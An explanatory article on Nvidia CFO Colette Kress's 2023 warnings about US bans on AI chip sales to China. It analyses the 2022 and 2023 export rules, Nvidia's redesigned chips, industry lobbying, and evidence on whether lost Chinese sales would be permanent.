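# Colette Kress's 2023 warning that barring Nvidia's AI chips from China would mean a "permanent loss" for US industry

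## What Kress said in June and August 2023, and what prompted it

In 2023, Colette Kress, chief financial officer of the American chip designer Nvidia, twice warned investors about a possible US ban on selling the company's AI chips to China. She said that a ban would do Nvidia little harm at first, but that US industry would permanently lose the chance to compete in China. She gave the warning on June 28, the day after a newspaper reported that the Commerce Department was considering tighter rules, and repeated it on August 23, when she presented Nvidia's quarterly results. The department issued its tighter rules that October.

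Nvidia, of Santa Clara, California, designs graphics processing units, or GPUs. These chips were first used to draw images on a screen, but they do many simple calculations at once, which is also what training an AI model requires. Nvidia therefore also sells GPUs for servers in data centers, where companies use them to train and run AI models. By early 2023 Nvidia dominated the market for AI chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, and in late May investors briefly valued the company at $1 trillion.

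### The 2022 rule and the chips made to fit it

On August 26, 2022, US officials told Nvidia that it would immediately need an export license to send China or Russia its A100 chip or the H100, the successor it was about to launch. An export license is government permission to ship a controlled product to a given country or customer. Tom's Hardware quoted the company's notice in *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. The officials cited the risk that the products would reach the Chinese military. Converge Digest reported that Nvidia's forecast for the quarter then under way had included about $400 million in sales to China that the order might block.

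Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), or BIS, the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued a general rule on advanced computing chips and the machines that make them. The chip provisions took effect on October 21. BIS would review most license applications for China under a presumption of denial, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's digest of the rule. This meant BIS would refuse a license unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise.

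BIS required a license for chips that had both high computing power and links to other chips that carry 600 gigabytes per second or more. A chip that fell short on either condition was exempt, however strong it was on the other. Link speed matters because the largest AI models are too big to train on one chip. Many chips share the work and keep passing results to one another, so slow links make training take longer. Fortune (2023) explained that fast links make a chip well suited to networking in a data center.

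Nvidia slowed the connections between chips to make the A800, which Chinese server makers were already advertising by November 2022, Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*. The A800 moved data between chips at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100. Nvidia's spokesperson said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to go faster. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, thought it looked like a repackaged A100, but he saw a significant drop in performance for data centers running thousands of them together.

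In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with the H100. The company would not describe the difference, but an industry source in China put the link speed of the new chip, the H800, at about half the H100's, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China’s export ban* (2023). The cloud divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the H800 by then. Nvidia could ship both modified chips without asking permission, until news in June 2023 put that arrangement in doubt.

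### The webinar of June 28

On June 27 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Commerce Department might require a license even for the A800, possibly from July. According to Fox Business's summary of the story, *US weighs new restrictions on AI chip exports to China*, officials were also considering limits on renting cloud computing to Chinese AI companies, but would probably wait until after Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen visited China. The next day Bloomberg's own sources confirmed the plan. Bloomberg Law's *US Is Planning New AI Chip Export Controls Aimed at Nvidia* (2023) described it as aimed partly at the A800, which fell just under the 2022 limits.

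Kress responded within a day, answering a question at an online event for investors. News accounts differ on the setting. CNN's Laura He, in *Nvidia says US curbs on AI chip sales to China would cause...*, placed her at an investment conference, Bloomberg described an online investor event, and other accounts described a call with reporters. The transcript, which GuruFocus (2023) dates to 16:00 GMT, noon in New York, opens with Harsh Kumar, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Sandler, thanking everyone who had signed on "for this webinar". The subject, according to the title of GuruFocus' *Piper Sandler Webinar*, was networks for AI. Kumar wanted to get China out of the way before the networking questions, so he asked Kress about "last night's press articles".

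Her reply is fullest in Laura He's account, and it contains separate claims about the near term, about US industry and about Nvidia.

Kress said that worldwide demand for Nvidia's products was strong enough that new restrictions would have no "immediate material impact on our financial results". ("Material" is a securities-law term meaning large enough to matter to a reasonable investor.) She did not explain why, but when buyers want more chips than a company can make, it can sell chips barred from China to other customers. Nvidia seems to have been in that position. In May it had told investors to expect revenue of $11 billion in the current quarter, up from $7.19 billion in the one before. In August Kress would recommend a lesser chip, the L40S, partly because a shortage of advanced packaging capacity did not limit its supply, which implies that the shortage did limit the supply of other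 chips. The reassurance applies better to future production than to chips already made. In its May quarterly filing, Nvidia had warned that it might be left with excess inventory if it could not sell its China versions in China.

In the sentence that made the headlines, Kress then said that over the long term, restrictions prohibiting the sale of data-center GPUs to China would mean "a permanent loss of opportunities for US industry to compete and lead" in that market. She described a loss to US industry, not just to Nvidia. She also spoke of a prohibition on data-center GPUs in general, whereas the Journal had reported a license requirement for chips like the A800. That is a large difference on paper, since a company can apply for a license, but it may have been small in practice because officials presumed denial, and Kress was probably entitled to treat the two as the same. She gave no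 figure or date, and did not explain why lost customers would not return.

She ended the same sentence by warning of an effect on Nvidia's "future business and financial results". Shareholders could hold her to this part most easily, but it was also the vaguest, because she didn't say how large the effect would be or when it would come. Since she had also offered reassurance about the near term, good results in the quarters after a ban would not contradict the warning. The case against tighter rules also now depended entirely on long-term harm, because she had just told everyone, including any officials listening, that Nvidia could absorb the initial impact.

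Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 3.2% that day and closed down 1.8%. They slid early in the session, before Kress started speaking at noon, so the slide mostly reflects the Journal's story. Her reassurance may have helped the recovery, but that can't be established from daily prices. Chinese companies' shares fell much further, so investors apparently agreed with Kress about who would suffer first. The server maker Inspur fell 10%, the most the Shenzhen exchange allows in a day, and lost another 5.3% on Thursday, when Baidu dropped 4.4% in Hong Kong. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote that the United States "could ruin China's AI party", because Chinese chips had no software ecosystem like Nvidia's to fall back on.

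### The earnings call of August 23

No new rule came in July. On August 23 Kress raised the subject herself, in her prepared remarks on Nvidia's quarterly earnings call. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* shows that she used almost the same words as in June. She said that a ban would have no immediate material impact because demand was strong, but that over the long term it would bring a permanent loss for US industry. The similarity suggests that Nvidia had settled on the language in advance and that her answer to Kumar was less spontaneous than the setting made it look.

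In August, Kress dropped the clause about Nvidia's own future results, so the warning mentioned only the loss to US industry. She also added a sentence before it, "We believe the current regulation is achieving the intended results." This was an argument to Washington that the 2022 rule already worked and another was unnecessary.

Kress offered no evidence for this claim, and the A800 and H800 can support either side. The rule forced Chinese companies to train on chips with slower links, which makes training slower and more expensive, but it also let them keep buying Nvidia chips that closely resembled the banned ones. Officials drafting a license requirement for the A800 had presumably decided that this continued access mattered more than the slower links.

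The call also makes it possible to work out what was at stake. China accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, a range that Kress gave both times and in August called historical. When she spoke in June, the latest known figure for data-center revenue was the $4.28 billion that Nvidia (2023) had reported for the three months to April 30, so China was bringing in roughly $0.9 to $1.1 billion a quarter. In the next quarter, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*, data-center revenue was $10.32 billion. China's share of that comes to between $2.1 and $2.6 billion, at least five times the $400 million that had been in danger a year earlier. (The figure of 22% that CNN gave for mainland China and Hong Kong measures something else: their share of all Nvidia's revenue in the previous year, gaming chips included.)

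These numbers support her calm about the short run. Data-center revenue had grown by $6 billion in one quarter, more than twice what China bought. Nvidia forecast total revenue of $16 billion for the following quarter, up from $13.5 billion, an increase about the size of its data-center business in China. If Nvidia had lost that business and found no other buyers for the chips, its revenue would have stayed roughly flat that quarter.

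In *US Chip Industry Faces Permanent Loss of Opportunity in China*, a report for the Shanghai business news service Yicai, Liao (2023) put the warning more bluntly than Kress had. Liao began by saying that restrictions "will" cause the loss, and quoted Kress's condition, "if implemented", only further down.

### A disclosure and an argument

Before Kress spoke in August, Simona Jankowski, who ran investor relations at Nvidia, read the usual caution that the call might include forward-looking statements and that actual results might differ materially. A forward-looking statement is a company's statement about its own future. US securities law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over such predictions if they label them and name the main risks. Kress's remarks on near-term results were forward-looking statements, and investors had good reason to want them after the Journal's story.

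Disclosure rules explain the remark about US industry less well, because they concern what might happen to the company, while a loss to the country's chip industry is a matter for policymakers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been openly making the case to them. In May he told the Financial Times that export controls left Nvidia and its peers working with "our hands tied behind our back", as Fortune (2023) reported. Kress, the finance chief, made a similar complaint in flatter language. Nvidia stood to gain if officials believed it, which is a reason to want evidence for the word "permanent" but little reason to think it false.

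Kress's remarks can be checked against Nvidia's 10-Q, the quarterly report that listed US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. The report includes a section on risk factors, or what could go wrong for the company, and the chief executive and chief financial officer each certify that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. Nvidia's 10-Q for the quarter that Kress had just presented is dated August 28, according to Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries* (2023). Press coverage focused more on another item in the report, a new license requirement for some shipments to the Middle East, but Fox Business also quoted the passage on China in *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips to some countries*.

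The near-term reassurance appears there almost word for word, but the passage on the long term is much more guarded than Kress was on the call. Nvidia wrote that over the long term its results and competitive position "may be harmed", and that it "may be effectively excluded from all or part of the China market". Kress had said that a ban "will result" in a permanent loss for US industry, while this passage covers only Nvidia and leaves out "permanent". It also lists more possible causes. Further export controls come first, but Chinese customers might also turn down the slower chips, buy from competitors or develop their own, none of which requires a new American rule.

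Nvidia had published much of this before the Journal's story. In its 10-Q for the previous quarter, which Kress signed on May 26, the company described further controls as likely and named the A800 and H800 among the products that the government might restrict at any time. It also said the licensing process would encourage Chinese customers to look for alternatives, including from suppliers in China, Europe and Israel. A month later, Kress told investors that barring the chips from China would mean a permanent loss for US industry.

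## The lobbying of 2023 and how the October rule worked

American chip companies spent much of 2023 arguing against tighter controls, and Kress's warning was part of that effort. Jensen Huang had used stronger language a month earlier, telling the Financial Times in May that losing the Chinese market would do "enormous damage to American companies", according to the Washington Examiner's *US-China chip war risks ‘enormous damage’ to tech industry, Nvidia CEO says* (2023). He also gave a reason that Kress left out, which was that Chinese companies would build their own chips if they could not buy American ones. He said the loss would also undercut the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that provided about $52 billion to expand chip manufacturing in the United States.

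### The chief executives go to Washington

In July Huang went to Washington with Pat Gelsinger of Intel and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm. China accounted for more than 60% of Qualcomm's revenue, about a quarter of Intel's and about a fifth of Nvidia's, according to *Chipmaker CEOs head to Washington to fight restrictions on selling to China* (Leonard and King, 2023). The companies did not expect to stop every new restriction, but they thought they had an opening because the Biden administration was trying to repair relations with Beijing and new controls would get in the way.

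On July 17 the three met Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan and Lael Brainard, the president's chief economic adviser, according to Fox Business' *Chipmakers push back on US restrictions on semiconductor exports to China*. They asked the officials to study the effect of existing controls and pause before adding more, according to Bloomberg's *Chip CEOs Urge US to Study Impact of China Curbs* (2023). A pause would have let Nvidia keep selling the A800 and H800.

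The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's trade group, made the same request publicly that morning. Its *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023) urged the administration to hold off until it had consulted industry and outside experts more extensively to establish whether the restrictions were narrow, clear, consistent and in line with those of US allies. The association proposed no end date, so the pause could have lasted a long time.

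Gelsinger told the officials that if Intel's market shrank by 20% or 30%, the company would need to build fewer factories, and its planned complex in Ohio would become much less necessary. Huang said that limiting sales of some Nvidia chips in China had only made the alternatives more popular. The executives also argued that the 2022 rule had not slowed Chinese companies much, because those companies bought more of the weaker chips and made up the rest of the difference with good software.

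That last argument is hard to reconcile with what Kress told investors five weeks later, that the current regulation was "achieving the intended results". Both can be true only if the government had intended something other than slowing Chinese AI. The argument was also risky to make to officials who were drafting a stricter rule. If the A800 and H800 had barely slowed anyone down, officials could decide that controls were pointless, or just as easily that they had set the limits in the wrong place.

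Sullivan answered publicly that Friday, at a security conference in Aspen. He agreed with the executives that controls should be strict but cover few technologies, an approach he called a "small yard, high fence". He said the existing rules already met that standard, since most sales of American-designed chips to China had continued. He hinted that more restrictions would follow.

Republicans in Congress were pushing for tighter rules. Mike Gallagher, who chaired a House committee on competition with China, said before the meetings that he was "alarmed" to see American chief executives advocating weaker controls. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls* (2023), chairman Michael McCaul called on the White House to update the 2022 rule and put national security ahead of commercial interests. National Review reported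 that Senator Marco Rubio accused the three executives of "putting profits ahead of national security". Giving way to the companies would have made it easy for Republicans to attack the Democratic administration.

The companies also approached think tanks. Communications Today's *Big chipmakers are lobbying to protect their China business*, a reprint of a New York Times article from October 2023, describes meetings that summer between Huang and the heads of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Atlantic Council. Nvidia's talks with fundraising staff at CSIS led several people, including Rand Corporation president Jason Matheny, to call the center with fears that Nvidia wanted to sideline Gregory Allen, a researcher there who supported export controls. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, said the company had never objected to Allen's work, and the head of CSIS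 told callers that companies had no say over its staff. Nvidia eventually gave the center $65,000, less than 1% of the center's annual donations.

Teter, who helped lead the campaign, said controls risked "spurring the development of an ecosystem that's led by competitors". This comes closer to explaining why a loss might be permanent than anything Kress said.

Nvidia's formal lobbying was small. The website Legis1 puts its spending before 2025 at $350,000 a year, a round figure that it does not break down, so the amount for 2023 itself is uncertain. Two people familiar with the rulemaking told the Times that the wider campaign had helped to delay the new restrictions and shorten the list of changes. (A Commerce Department spokesperson said only that the department chose the timing and scope for maximum impact.)

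The delay was worth a lot to Nvidia. The Journal had reported that a license requirement might come as early as July, but BIS did not issue one until October 17. In the quarter that ended on October 29, Nvidia brought in roughly $2.9 to $3.6 billion from China and the other destinations that the rule would cover, based on totals and percentages in its *Form 8-K* (2023) of November 21. Even if lobbying accounts for only a few weeks of the delay, it earned Nvidia many times what it cost, though the rule still restricted the A800 and the H800.

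### What BIS changed

The A800 and H800 exceeded the 2022 rule's performance limit of 4,800 and avoided the license requirement only because of their slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned that some chips the 2022 rule did not cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did.

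So BIS dropped the link-speed test. The document is somewhat confusing on this point, because BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the parameter. But the new definition of a controlled chip contains no link-speed limit, and lawyers writing in the National Law Review also said BIS had removed it.

BIS kept the figure of 4,800 and defined more exactly how to calculate it. The measure is now total processing performance, or TPP:

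TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of the arithmetic in training an AI model. The formula includes a factor of 2 because chip makers' datasheets count each step as two operations. The score therefore equals the advertised operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers that the chip multiplies. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers gets the same score. Multiplying by the bit length stops a maker from lowering a chip's score by quoting only one format, and if the formats give different scores, the highest counts.

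Many Nvidia chips can skip some of the zeros in a calculation, a feature called sparsity. Nvidia often advertises the resulting doubled speed in its datasheets, but BIS counts only the speed without sparsity.

The new part of the rule was performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Only silicon with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface and are used in advanced manufacturing processes, counts toward the area. BIS added the test because buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by using more, smaller chips to get the same computing power. If Nvidia had split the A100 into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the same performance density as the original, because the area would have shrunk along with the performance.

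For a data-center chip going to China, the two measures combined as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

Advance notice was a lighter procedure under a new license exception, Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to decide whether the exporter could use the exception, which did not cover military customers. BIS meant this middle tier for weaker chips that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large models.

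Chips not designed or marketed for data centers faced looser restrictions. Those below 4,800 TPP were exempt, whatever their density, and those at 4,800 or above qualified for advance notice. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, was above the threshold, so it came under the rule even though the rule was about military AI.

BIS also extended the chip controls, which in 2022 had covered China and Macau, to more countries. The new controls covered every destination in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the government uses for national security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes, except for countries that also belonged to A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam were now covered, but Israel was not. BIS would presume approval of license applications for most of the added countries and denial for China, Macau and the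 other arms-embargo destinations.

The presumption of denial also applied to Chinese companies abroad. A company needed a license anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargo country. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China.

Commenters on the 2022 rule had raised a version of Kress's argument, and BIS answered some of them in the new document. It conceded that controls might let Chinese suppliers fill gaps in the market, but said it had targeted "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make itself. It also promised to watch for changes. This defense holds only while China cannot make the chips, and Huang expected the controls to lead China to make its own.

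### Running the numbers on Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's published speeds, without sparsity, and the approximate areas of its chips give the following scores.

| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 and H800 (fastest versions) | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
| L4 | 242 | 8 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 |
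| H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

The A800 has the same score as the A100 because Nvidia had changed only the links, which no longer counted. That score was just 4% over the limit. The H800's score was more than three times the limit, so no small adjustment could have brought it under. The density test was meant for products like the L4, a small data-center chip. Its TPP is less than half of 4,800, but it still needs a license because it packs that performance into little silicon.

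Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is less than half the main limit and only 32 points below 2,400, where the wider of the two notice bands begins. Because its TPP is still above 1,600, the H20 also had to stay under a density of 3.2, and its density is 2.9. It therefore needed neither a license nor advance notice.

The H20 passed partly because of its large area. Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100 and left much of the computing circuitry inactive. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a chip smaller than 740 square millimeters, the density would have reached 3.2 and the H20 would have fallen into the notice tier. BIS wrote the density test to catch small, dense chips, but it also gave Nvidia a reason to sell a large chip that was mostly idle.

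For training, the H20 was a big step down from the H800. A customer would need almost seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H800. But with the link-speed test gone, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice what the H800 had. BIS had set no limit on memory either, and the H20 had more and faster memory than the standard H100. Those strengths matter most when a company serves a finished model to users, because the chip then often spends more time fetching data than calculating. BIS had written its limits with training in mind, and the H20 was a reasonable product for that other work.

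### The first weeks under the rule

Nvidia (2023) told investors about the rule on the day BIS announced it, in a filing that Kress signed. She listed the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, and any system containing them, among the affected products. She warned that Nvidia might have to move some operations out of the listed countries and could not count on getting licenses. Because demand was strong worldwide, she again expected no meaningful near-term effect on results. She did not repeat the warning about a permanent loss for US industry. Such a filing is an unusual place for a policy argument, and the decision she had argued against had already been made.

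The rule was due to take effect on November 17. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was hurrying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then, according to Fortune (2023), which cited the Journal. But on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the license requirement applied immediately to data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported. The government's reasons are not public, but BIS had written in the rule that long delays let Chinese buyers stockpile.

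Kress again expected no meaningful near-term effect, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. A week later, the Journal reported that Nvidia might have to cancel $5 billion of Chinese orders, about two quarters of sales at that summer's rate. Its shares fell about 2.5% in early trading and then recovered.

On November 21 Kress gave the first official forecast of the rule's effect on sales. Nvidia expected sales to China and the other affected destinations to "decline significantly" in the quarter ending in January, but expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for it. She said those destinations usually accounted for 20% to 25% of data-center revenue. In June and August she had given the same range for China alone, so either the other destinations bought little or the range was broad enough to include them.

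Nvidia still expected total revenue to rise, from $18.1 billion to about $20 billion. But Kress also said that the forecast would have been higher without the new rule (King, 2023, *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China*), which qualifies her earlier reassurance. Evidently Nvidia could not sell every barred chip to someone else at the same price, so the rule cost it revenue that quarter, and growth in other markets hid the loss.

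Kress said on the same occasion that Nvidia was working on new chips for China that would not trigger the restrictions. They would arrive within months, too late to help that quarter's results.

Raimondo responded to such redesigns on December 2, at a defense conference in California. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit and the result let China do AI, she would "control it the very next day" (Martin, 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). She acknowledged that some chief executives in the audience had been "a little cranky" with her over lost revenue, and told them national security mattered more. She also asked Congress for more money because BIS had a budget of only $200 million.

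Taken literally, the threat left companies no safe way to design chips for China, because even a chip that met the published limits could be barred. BIS had taken a year to rewrite the 2022 rule after Nvidia designed around it, but the government could act faster by writing to the company directly, as it had in August 2022 and October 2023. Nvidia still went ahead with three new chips for China, including the H20.

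## Why lost sales in China might or might not be permanent

Huang, Teter and the industry's consultants supplied most of the argument for a permanent loss. The argument is roughly that losing Chinese sales would leave American chip companies with less money for research. Chinese programmers who couldn't get Nvidia's chips would learn to work with other ones and have little reason to switch back. Chinese chipmakers would gain revenue and experience in a home market without their strongest competitor, and in time they would take customers from American companies in other countries as well.

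Whether the loss would be permanent depends on what happens after a ban begins. If the ban only reduces Nvidia's sales, they can resume when the US government lifts it. They cannot easily resume if Chinese customers are happy with a rival's chips, or if the Chinese government no longer lets them buy American ones. A customer who switches to another American chipmaker is lost to Nvidia but not to US industry, though Kress was talking about a ban that would apply to all American suppliers.

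### Less money for research

Chip companies spend heavily before they sell anything. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* explains that lower sales therefore raise the cost per chip and leave less money for the next generation. Nvidia does not run its own chip factories, so its up-front costs are mainly in designing chips and writing software.

The best-known estimate of the damage predates the 2022 rule. In *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, Varas and Varadarajan (2020) of Boston Consulting Group modeled a complete ban on sales of American chips to Chinese companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbied for the pause in 2023, commissioned the study. They split the 2018 market into 32 types of chip, estimated what Chinese device makers bought from American companies in each, and assumed those buyers would switch to other suppliers.

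In the study's model, American companies' revenue falls by $83 billion, or 37%, and their share of the world market drops from 48% to about 30%. Research spending falls by at least 30% if companies keep spending the same share of revenue on it, and by up to 60% if they also try to protect shareholders' returns. Companies lose $62 billion in revenue from Chinese customers and another $25 billion because they fall behind after cutting research, though a small gain elsewhere offsets part of the total. That $25 billion is the study's closest equivalent to Kress's "permanent loss", but it follows from an assumption that companies lose their technical lead when they cut research.

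A newer estimate, *Decoupling Risks* (2025), leaves that effect out. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants Washington to keep chip controls to a minimum, published the report, and its acknowledgments name no sponsor. Trelysa Long, the author, assumed that American companies would lose all $77 billion of the chip sales they made in China in 2024. She multiplied that loss by 17.7%, the share of revenue that the industry spends on research, which gives a cut of about $14 billion from total research spending of $56 billion.

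Long's model does not include the effect of reduced research on chip quality. After five years of decoupling, American companies have 38% of the world market, compared with 48% without it, but their share recovers to almost 40% after ten years. Chinese companies gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion in lost sales, because Long divided those sales among other countries according to their existing market shares. South Korea gains the most, mainly in memory chips. The estimate therefore shows a large loss of sales but gives little support to the idea that Chinese companies would overtake American ones.

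Both studies also cover every kind of chip, including those in phones and cars, while Kress was talking about data-center GPUs. In mid-2023, Nvidia was selling these GPUs in China at a rate of $8 to $10 billion a year. Losing those sales would be close to ITIF's mildest scenario, in which American companies lose a tenth of their Chinese revenue and spend about $1 billion less on research.

Nvidia's accounts allow a more direct comparison. The figures below are in billions of dollars. The China figures are 20% to 25% of data-center revenue, the range Kress gave.

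| | Three months to April 30, 2023 | Three months to July 30, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| Data-center revenue from China | 0.9–1.1 | 2.1–2.6 |
| Research and development | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Operating profit | 2.1 | 6.8 |

In the second of these quarters, Nvidia's sales in China slightly exceeded its research spending. Its operating profit after paying for that research was $6.8 billion. At Nvidia's average gross margin of 70%, the Chinese sales contributed $1.4 to $1.8 billion of that profit. If Nvidia had lost all those sales and found no other buyers, its operating profit would still have been about $5 billion.

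The figures also cast doubt on the assumption that research spending rises with revenue. Nvidia's revenue rose by 88% from one quarter to the next, while its research spending rose by 9%, so a lack of money was evidently not limiting its research that summer. However, this was during an extraordinary boom, and losing sales in China would matter more in a weaker market.

Most companies cannot easily replace Chinese customers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a staff paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had placed on restricted lists. They compared these suppliers with similar American exporters to China, from three years before each listing to three years after. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%. Their share prices dropped by 2.5% more than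 market movements would explain, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. The suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in friendly countries within the three years.

This is better evidence for Kress than the industry models, because it measures what happened to real companies. But it covers listings of individual customers in many industries, not the chip rules. The suppliers also did not significantly cut their capital spending, which suggested to the researchers that long-term investment opportunities had changed little. In a later paper, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that the share prices recovered. This does not mean the Chinese business came back, since investors may have stopped selling or demanded a higher return, but the $130 billion was evidently not a permanent loss to shareholders.

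In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher measured research spending directly. He sorted 30 large chip companies by whether their managers had told investors that the controls affected them. In the two years after the October 2022 rule, the affected companies spent 68% more on research than in the two years before it, while the others spent 27% more. Schumacher acknowledged that the affected companies also gained the most from the AI boom, so they might have spent even more without the rule. Still, there was no collapse like the one Varas and Varadarajan described.

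One reason was the chip shortage behind Kress's reassurance about the near term. Two and a half years later, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favors the controls, argued in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that when memory and packaging are scarce, making older chips for China means making fewer new ones for the United States and its allies. During such a shortage, a ban changes who gets the chips more than how much Nvidia earns, although the October rule did cost it some revenue.

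### Leaving CUDA

The shortage does not remove the worry about programmers. Nvidia may earn the same from a chip whether it goes to Microsoft or Alibaba, but if Microsoft gets it, Alibaba's engineers have to use something else. Many AI programs depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which provides code and tools for running calculations in parallel. To use another company's chips, engineers have to adapt their programs and learn new tools. Varas and Varadarajan expected China to need years to build alternative hardware and software and switch its systems to them.

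Once developers had settled on a Chinese platform, the same difficulty would discourage them from switching back to Nvidia, because they would have to rewrite working programs. This is probably the best technical reason to think Nvidia might not regain lost customers.

In *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, doubted that the attachment to Nvidia is so strong. Anthropic originally trained its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs but had since moved most of its computing to other hardware, including Amazon's Trainium chips. Google had moved to processors of its own design. CNAS argued that if these companies could leave Nvidia without any political pressure, Chinese companies with their government's backing could too, even if the United States kept selling to them.

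That is a good argument against selling chips to keep China dependent, but it also weakens the case that a loss would be permanent. If engineers can leave CUDA in a few years, they can leave a Chinese platform too, and Nvidia could try to win them back with a better chip. Anthropic and Google also moved to other American chips, so the business Nvidia lost stayed within US industry.

Two years after the October 2023 rule, Chinese developers still found it hard to switch away from CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. IFP wrote in December 2025 that software for the chips of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, often malfunctioned and was hard to fix, and that Chinese companies still trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips.

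### A home market for Chinese chipmakers

Beijing wanted to replace American chips long before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its "Made in China 2025" plan called for domestic suppliers to meet 80% of the country's needs by 2030, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. In May 2023, a month before Kress's first warning, China barred operators of key infrastructure from buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. American companies could evidently lose the Chinese market even without new US rules.

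It is unclear how much the controls added to losses that American companies would have had anyway. Varas and Varadarajan estimated that American companies would lose 2 to 5 percentage points of world market share from China's industrial plan alone, compared with 18 under a full ban. The loss would be larger under a ban because Chinese buyers would have to replace every American supplier, even with a worse one, whereas under the plan they would replace foreign suppliers only where a competitive Chinese one existed.

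Controls may also have changed what Chinese companies wanted. A government can set targets, but its companies may still prefer the better foreign product. Tech Policy Press's *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* describes companies that once preferred American chips but now increasingly design products for Chinese ones. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Ren, the head of Huawei, said he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Crosignani and colleagues found the same behavior on a smaller scale, with Chinese companies that lost American suppliers forming new relationships with Chinese ones.

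IFP thought American sales would make little difference to Chinese chipmakers. It expected Beijing to guarantee them customers through purchasing mandates and import restrictions, whatever Washington did. It also estimated that Chinese companies could not make enough chips to meet the country's demand. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, a ban on Nvidia's chips brings it few extra sales, though it may be able to charge more.

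Chinese production was limited mainly because the United States and its allies also restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made this central to his case for the controls. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he wrote that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could not get past the generation of manufacturing technology that Nvidia had used for the A100 in 2020. He calculated that, even on generous assumptions, Huawei's chips would provide only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, and he expected the share to fall. ITIF (2025) opposed broad bans on chips but also supported the limits on equipment.

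Chinese chipmakers gain less from Nvidia's absence if they cannot buy the equipment to make competing chips. But restrictions on that equipment may not hold them back for long. The United States cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and in September 2023, weeks after Kress repeated her warning, Huawei presented a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. *Balancing the Ledger*, a CSIS paper, attributes that success largely to foreign equipment that SMIC had managed to buy despite the restrictions. The paper treats the idea that the United States and its allies could significantly slow China as still only a hypothesis.

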